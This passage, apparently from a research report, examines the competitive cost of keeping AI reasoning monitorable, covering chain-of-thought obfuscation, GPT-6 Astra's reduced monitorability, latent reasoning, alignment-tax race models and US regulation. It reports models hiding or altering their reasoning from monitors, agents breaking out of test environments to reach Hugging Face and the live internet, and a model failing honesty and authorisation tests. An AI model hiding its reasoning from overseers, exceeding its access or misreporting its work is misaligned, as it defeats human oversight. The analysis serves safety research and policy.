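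Even a developer that follows the policy perfectly has no guarantee that the reasoning will stay readable. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* identifies two ways that grading only the output can change the reasoning. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking outputs may generalize and write safe-looking reasoning too. Second, because a model's output depends on the text before it, innocent-looking reasoning may make an acceptable output more likely, and training then reinforces both. The paper tests a mitigation for each problem and reports improvements.

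Redwood Research adds that developers sometimes fine-tune new models on the outputs of older ones, which could pass on reasoning that was already hard to monitor. It suspects that such indirect effects may matter more than the small amount of accidental grading. The policy of leaving reasoning ungraded also doesn't stop the drift that Sullivan and Koller describe, because it removes one training pressure to hide reasoning but adds none to keep it clear.

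### Lower monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

In December 2025, OpenAI found that reinforcement learning had not materially reduced monitorability in two of its frontier training runs, but warned that much larger runs might reduce it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and had more control over what it wrote there. Much of the evidence about the consequences comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so we can infer less from it about ordinary use.

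The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's system card, which calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial" and reports that Astra is less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths. Because this comparison holds length roughly equal, shorter outputs alone can't explain the decrease.

OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves better than Sol, with about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the flags depended on the chain of thought, some of that drop could come from reasoning that reveals less rather than from better behaviour. The overview doesn't separate the two explanations.

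After training, OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, which it says takes significant computation. When the reasoning reveals less, the same computation provides a weaker check. OpenAI has not established why monitorability fell, and doesn't say in its overview what reversing the decrease would require.

### Shorter reasoning and reasoning without text

Developers have good reason to shorten written reasoning, because a model produces its tokens one at a time and the user has to wait for all of them. Some cuts can also improve accuracy. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that each problem has a best length of reasoning, beyond which R1's accuracy falls, and that R1 can't control the length itself. If a model writes 8,000 tokens at 100 tokens a second but would be most accurate at 5,000, stopping there would save 30 of the 80 seconds and make a correct answer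 more likely.

Sometimes a model can skip the reasoning. Yu and colleagues trained a second set of models to answer their puzzles directly. On puzzles where the written reasoning had been insufficient and had hardly affected the answer, the direct models were about 5 percentage points more accurate on average. An overseer loses little without the reasoning on those puzzles, since it had revealed almost nothing. On the other puzzles, the models that reasoned first were 18 points more accurate.

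Shortening reasoning can also remove useful steps, making it harder for a weaker model to follow. Roytburg and colleagues found that reasoning from the most efficient models was among the least helpful to weaker models trying to finish the problem. OpenAI also warns that length limits give models an incentive to reason less.

A penalty for length can also make the remaining text harder to read. If every token lowers the reward, shorthand gets a higher reward than clear English that works equally well. Sullivan and Koller cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues in which models compressed text into a form that people couldn't read but other models could still use with little loss. A developer who wants both speed and oversight would have to penalise repetition without penalising explanation, which is harder than counting tokens.

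Models can write even less text by reasoning in their internal states, the numbers that pass between their layers. One design, the looped Transformer, sends these numbers through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used looped Transformers in Astra. The safety experts it interviewed feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could see a model's reasoning steps. They did not necessarily blame the design for making Astra itself harder to monitor.

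Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that internal reasoning limits what an overseer can see even if training puts no pressure on the model to hide anything. They suggest studying hybrid designs that keep some of the reasoning in text. It is still unknown how much accuracy or speed a hybrid would lose. That loss matters more than the loss from a language reward, because a developer can add a language reward to an existing training run, but a model built to reason internally has no text for the reward to count. Making its reasoning readable could mean training a different model.

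## Whether competing developers would pay

A developer that restores an oversight property competes with developers that haven't. In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Leike argues that this competition could keep alignment methods from being used. If several companies have roughly equally capable models, customers who care about a task will move to whichever model does it best. A business that uses a model through an API can switch suppliers with little work. He thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in such a market.

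Leike's example is DALL·E 2, an image generator that OpenAI launched with safety restrictions that also blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer restrictions, and more people adopted them. He notes that this is only a correlation, because the products differed in other ways. He adds that even a company without competitors has reason to avoid the tax, since a weaker model is worth less to customers.

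Developers now advertise leads smaller than 10%. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam by 5.5% at a twentieth of the cost, and OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% at less than a third. Points on different tests aren't equivalent, but a 20-point legibility tax like the one in Kirchner and colleagues' experiment would erase either lead several times over.

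A fall in the cost of running models doesn't by itself reduce the tax from oversight, because rivals can cut their costs too. If a new model costs a third as much to run as the last one, a developer could double the computation for each answer to add oversight and still charge less than before. But customers compare its price with what rivals charge today, and if a rival runs an equally cheap model without the extra computation, the developer's tax is still 100%.

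How much a given drawback matters also depends on what developers are competing over. Kokotajlo imagines one AI system starting to improve itself very rapidly. A project that finished 100 days late would lose, even if its system was twice as capable at half the price. In another of his scenarios, AI spreads through the economy over decades, so cost and performance matter but when a project finishes hardly does. The delay from extra training steps for an opponent would be a serious handicap in the first scenario, while losing accuracy on every answer would be worse in the second.

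### A race in which precautions lower the odds of winning

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model the competition argument as a game in *Racing to the Precipice*. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

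A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after any disaster, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers s by a small amount ε, two things change:

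- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so it gains εse/μ.
- It would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier, so it loses ε/n.

Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the loss. This gives a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where e is the enmity between teams and n is the number of teams. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If enmity falls to one half, the chance drops to zero with two teams and to 60% with five.

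Knowing more about rivals usually makes the race more dangerous. If the two teams in the first example can see each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from one half to two thirds, because a leader with a close rival cuts its precautions to stay ahead. AI companies are probably closer to this case, since they publish benchmark scores with every release.

The game can also model a cheaper retrofit, although Armstrong and colleagues didn't use it that way. In their version, each unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. If it lowers the score by k units instead, the same calculation gives s = μ/(ken). For the five teams above, halving k from 1 to 0.5 doubles the safety level to 0.4 and lowers the chance of disaster from 80% to 60%. Cheaper oversight would therefore reduce risk even if no team became more cautious.

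In a second, less hopeful model, competition can completely cancel the benefit of a safety improvement. Modeling Cooperation, a group that built an interactive version of work by Robert Trager and colleagues, explains that companies may use the improvement to take more risk, much as drivers may go faster once they have seat belts. Suppose a critic halves the number of serious errors an agent makes on each job. A company under pressure might then give the agent jobs where errors are twice as likely, and its customers would suffer as many as before.

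The exception is when companies have already pushed performance so high that going further is impractically expensive. Risk then falls because they can't convert extra safety into extra performance. Small reductions in the cost of safety may therefore not reduce risk until the cost has fallen far enough for companies to reach that limit.

Both models leave out reasons a developer might itself want oversight. The 2013 game is a single winner-take-all race with no customers, so a developer can't attract business by taking precautions.

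### What could make oversight pay

Some customers should be willing to pay for output that is easier to check. GPT-6.2 Astra costs $40 per million output tokens, so a separate 2,000-token explanation would cost 8 cents. A reviewer who earns $30 an hour costs 50 cents a minute, so the explanation would pay for itself if it saved ten seconds. Developers already use OpenAI's code reviewer, a successful product of this kind, to find bugs they would otherwise have to look for.

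However, the explanation doesn't help a customer who doesn't check it. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, about a third of pull requests received no human review. Buyers may also reward qualities that only make output look easy to check. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra's documents "read less like AI", and InfoCity reports that the model used 22% fewer output tokens on a test of professional tasks. Shorter text is more pleasant to read, but it may leave out the step that a reviewer needs, as Kim and Lee's neat translation of the library problem did.

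A retrofit might also improve performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, says that some design choices might make systems both safer and more capable. More often, it says, developers will have to improve a safe design until the disadvantage of choosing it is small. It recommends measuring that disadvantage on realistic tasks and gives readable reasoning as an example. But a developer who adopts a retrofit for its accuracy has no reason to keep the oversight property if removing it raises accuracy further.

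Incidents could make poor oversight expensive. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a race in which teams share the market in proportion to their speed, but a team that ignores safety may be found out and earn nothing. If ignoring safety doubles a team's speed, a team that does so against a careful rival gets two thirds of the market instead of half, unless it is found out. Leaving aside the risk of disaster and the cost of precautions, being careful earns the team more only if the chance of being found out is more than one in four.

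Real markets seem to punish companies less than that. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents. The next month, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was raising money at a $1.25 trillion valuation. Nobody knows how much higher the valuation would have been without the incidents, but the company didn't lose its market.

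### The exception for alignment research

Leike thinks a much larger tax could be acceptable for AI systems that do alignment research, because they aren't competing for customers. In his example, aligning a new model would cost 1% of its development budget if the research system had no tax. A 1,000% tax adds ten times that amount, bringing the total to 11%. He says even a hundredfold tax might be acceptable, depending on the numbers.

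The result depends heavily on alignment work's initial share of the development budget. A hundredfold tax would raise that share from 1% to 101%, or from 0.1% to about 10%.

The example also assumes that the tax doesn't rise much from one generation of models to the next. If it began at 1,000% and tripled each time, the same 1% of work would take 11% of the budget, then 31%, then 91%. Leike contrasts this with work that leads to a permanent solution, where the cost would arise only once. The tax would then matter little unless it pushed the total above what humanity could raise in time.

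Delay still matters for alignment research, because other developers keep making AI more capable while the research goes on. This favours retrofits that use more computation over those that use more of people's time. A system can make ten attempts at once, so using ten times the computation needn't slow it down. But a person who needs an hour to review an experiment will hold it up for an hour, however much computation the company buys.

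In practice, it's hard to separate alignment research from commercial competition, because companies sell the same models they use for research. According to InfoCity, GPT-6.2 Astra is the first public model that OpenAI rates "High" for its ability to speed up AI development. If OpenAI trained this model to be more legible but less accurate, it would also be selling the less accurate version, unless it paid to train a second one. Translations, repeated attempts and human review fit Leike's exception better, because a developer can use them on alignment work alone.

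*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models AI companies that divide their computing power between customers, capability research and safety research. Any computing power a company uses for a heavily taxed research system is unavailable for serving customers or catching up with a rival.

### What developers have done so far

In February 2026, Anthropic revised its published safety policy and dropped its unconditional pledge to pause development. That fits the competition argument, since a pledge that binds only one company leaves its rivals free to overtake it.

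OpenAI, which had competitors just as close, paused training twice later that year. The first pause came in August, after its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing. The second began in September, after a model in training exploited a configuration error and reached an outside chatbot, and lasted 11 days. The Tribune reports that OpenAI used the time to have teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them reach the live internet, and OpenAI had the flaws repaired before it resumed training on 1 October.

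OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the statement Bloomberg quotes, OpenAI said the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done. Confession training targets a similar fault, so the decision is some evidence that a developer will hold back a model that doesn't report truthfully enough on itself.

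But these were delays, which Leike would count as a time-to-deployment tax. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, between two and a half and seven weeks after customers would have received GPT-6.1, and presented it as better and cheaper than its rival. A company can recover from a delay of a few weeks, but a legibility tax makes its model less accurate than it could have been on every task for as long as the model is on sale. The pauses and the cancelled release don't show that any developer would accept such a tax.

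OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without internet access and will continue to do so until it has adequate safeguards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. This could make the models worse at tasks that depend on live websites, though OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of how much worse. The restriction contains the models during training but doesn't make their work easier to check.

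The release of GPT-6 Astra is a closer test, because OpenAI knew that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that, in one set of tests, Astra followed instructions to alter its own chain of thought 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI accepted the continuing computing cost of monitoring Astra's actions more, but it did not delay the release until the model's reasoning was as easy to monitor as Sol's.

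OpenAI hadn't established why monitorability fell, so we can't conclude that it refused a known remedy. Its 2025 research had suggested one option, using a smaller model that reasons at length, but this takes more computation per answer.

The problem may grow with the next models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) examines how well models perform without written reasoning and how far they can control what they write. Models that predicted text better before further training, and models with some newer designs, were better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on other models' output could increase that control over what they write. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

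The two measures are only indirect evidence. The magazine Inc. Russia notes that in separate tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading a monitor. Still, some of the changes that make models more capable also contribute to the problem, so a developer can't expect to avoid it just by building better models.

### The "universal verifier"

In 2025, the press reported that OpenAI was using a "universal verifier" in its commercial training. Drawing on leaks to The Information, The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely* describes it as a system that automatically rates a model's answers, even on subjective tasks such as creative writing. OpenAI also used it to train the model that reached gold-medal standard at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

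The universal verifier's name recalls the prover-verifier games that OpenAI had published a year earlier, but its reported purpose was different. Kirchner and colleagues used a much smaller verifier so that the prover would have to write solutions people could check. The universal verifier was reportedly meant to extend reinforcement learning to tasks without an answer key, which would make the model more capable. A developer with that aim would want the strongest verifier it could afford to run, and would have no reason to accept a 20-point loss of accuracy in exchange for readable solutions.

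The report is evidence that OpenAI adopted learned verifiers, but only weak evidence that it adopted checkability training, because The Decoder's account doesn't describe a weaker judge or a prover trained to deceive it. If OpenAI's method uses neither, it is closer to reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with a better judge.

### What the rules require

Regulation could remove the competitive disadvantage by placing the same burden on every developer. In Gan's model, one company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals only partly match it. Three competing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common limit on capability research, set to serve the companies' joint interest, would extend this to 69 months.

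In Gan's model, making every company do more safety research helps less than making them all slow down. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Raising every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers that chance to 53.6%, while the common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1%. The inputs are illustrative, so the order of the results is more informative than the percentages. The model covers research speed rather than product accuracy, but a company deciding whether to accept a legibility tax that its competitors avoid faces a similar problem.

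Governments could instead pay the companies that take more care. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that such subsidies don't reliably make AI safer unless the recipients are much more concerned about safety than their competitors.

In the United States, the main requirements so far concern disclosure and audits. Tam's *United States* describes the state laws below, and Gan describes the White House accord, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026.

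| Rule | Timing | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Make their safety frameworks public and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting |
| Illinois's law | Audits begin in 2028 | Annual independent audits of compliance |
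| Connecticut's law | Adopted | Internal channels for reporting risks, and protection for whistleblowers |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed in September 2026 | Four layers of safety controls and audits, with no penalties |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Neither account mentions a requirement that a model's answers or reasoning be legible. An auditor in Illinois might still examine legibility if a developer's safety framework promised it, but that would give developers a reason not to promise it.

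Voluntary commitments come slightly closer. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models, and said that this fulfilled its commitments under the accord. Apollo Research, one of the four, will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will test, among other claims, whether the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

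Apollo can publish an unfavourable finding, although OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for that finding. As thezvi describes it, the arrangement would not oblige OpenAI to train a more readable model. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* recommended even less in 2025, only that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. In *Suspicious Minds*, Winter (2026) takes the stronger position that advances in capability can't come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI.

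Some developers now support binding rules. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI has endorsed compulsory outside reviews. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. The bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and submit to regular reviews by registered outside evaluators. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that the model posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage.

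Those rules would spread the cost of testing and reporting across the largest companies, but the summary includes no standard for legible output or reasoning. A developer could comply and still train its next model on answers alone. Under the framework behind the bill, the rules would cover only companies that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. If Congress added a legibility standard with the same thresholds, customers who disliked the loss of accuracy could switch to a smaller, exempt developer.

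A standard would also need a test that developers couldn't pass just by training for it. OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests, which regulators could use as a starting point. But a model that can control its reasoning well could make that reasoning clear during tests and less clear in actual use.

Congress is unlikely to settle this quickly. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on the most advanced models, but expects divided government to make their scope and timing uncertain. Democrats won both houses in November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are already resisting a special panel on AI because it would take over part of their committees' work. Lau and colleagues think the states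 may move faster.
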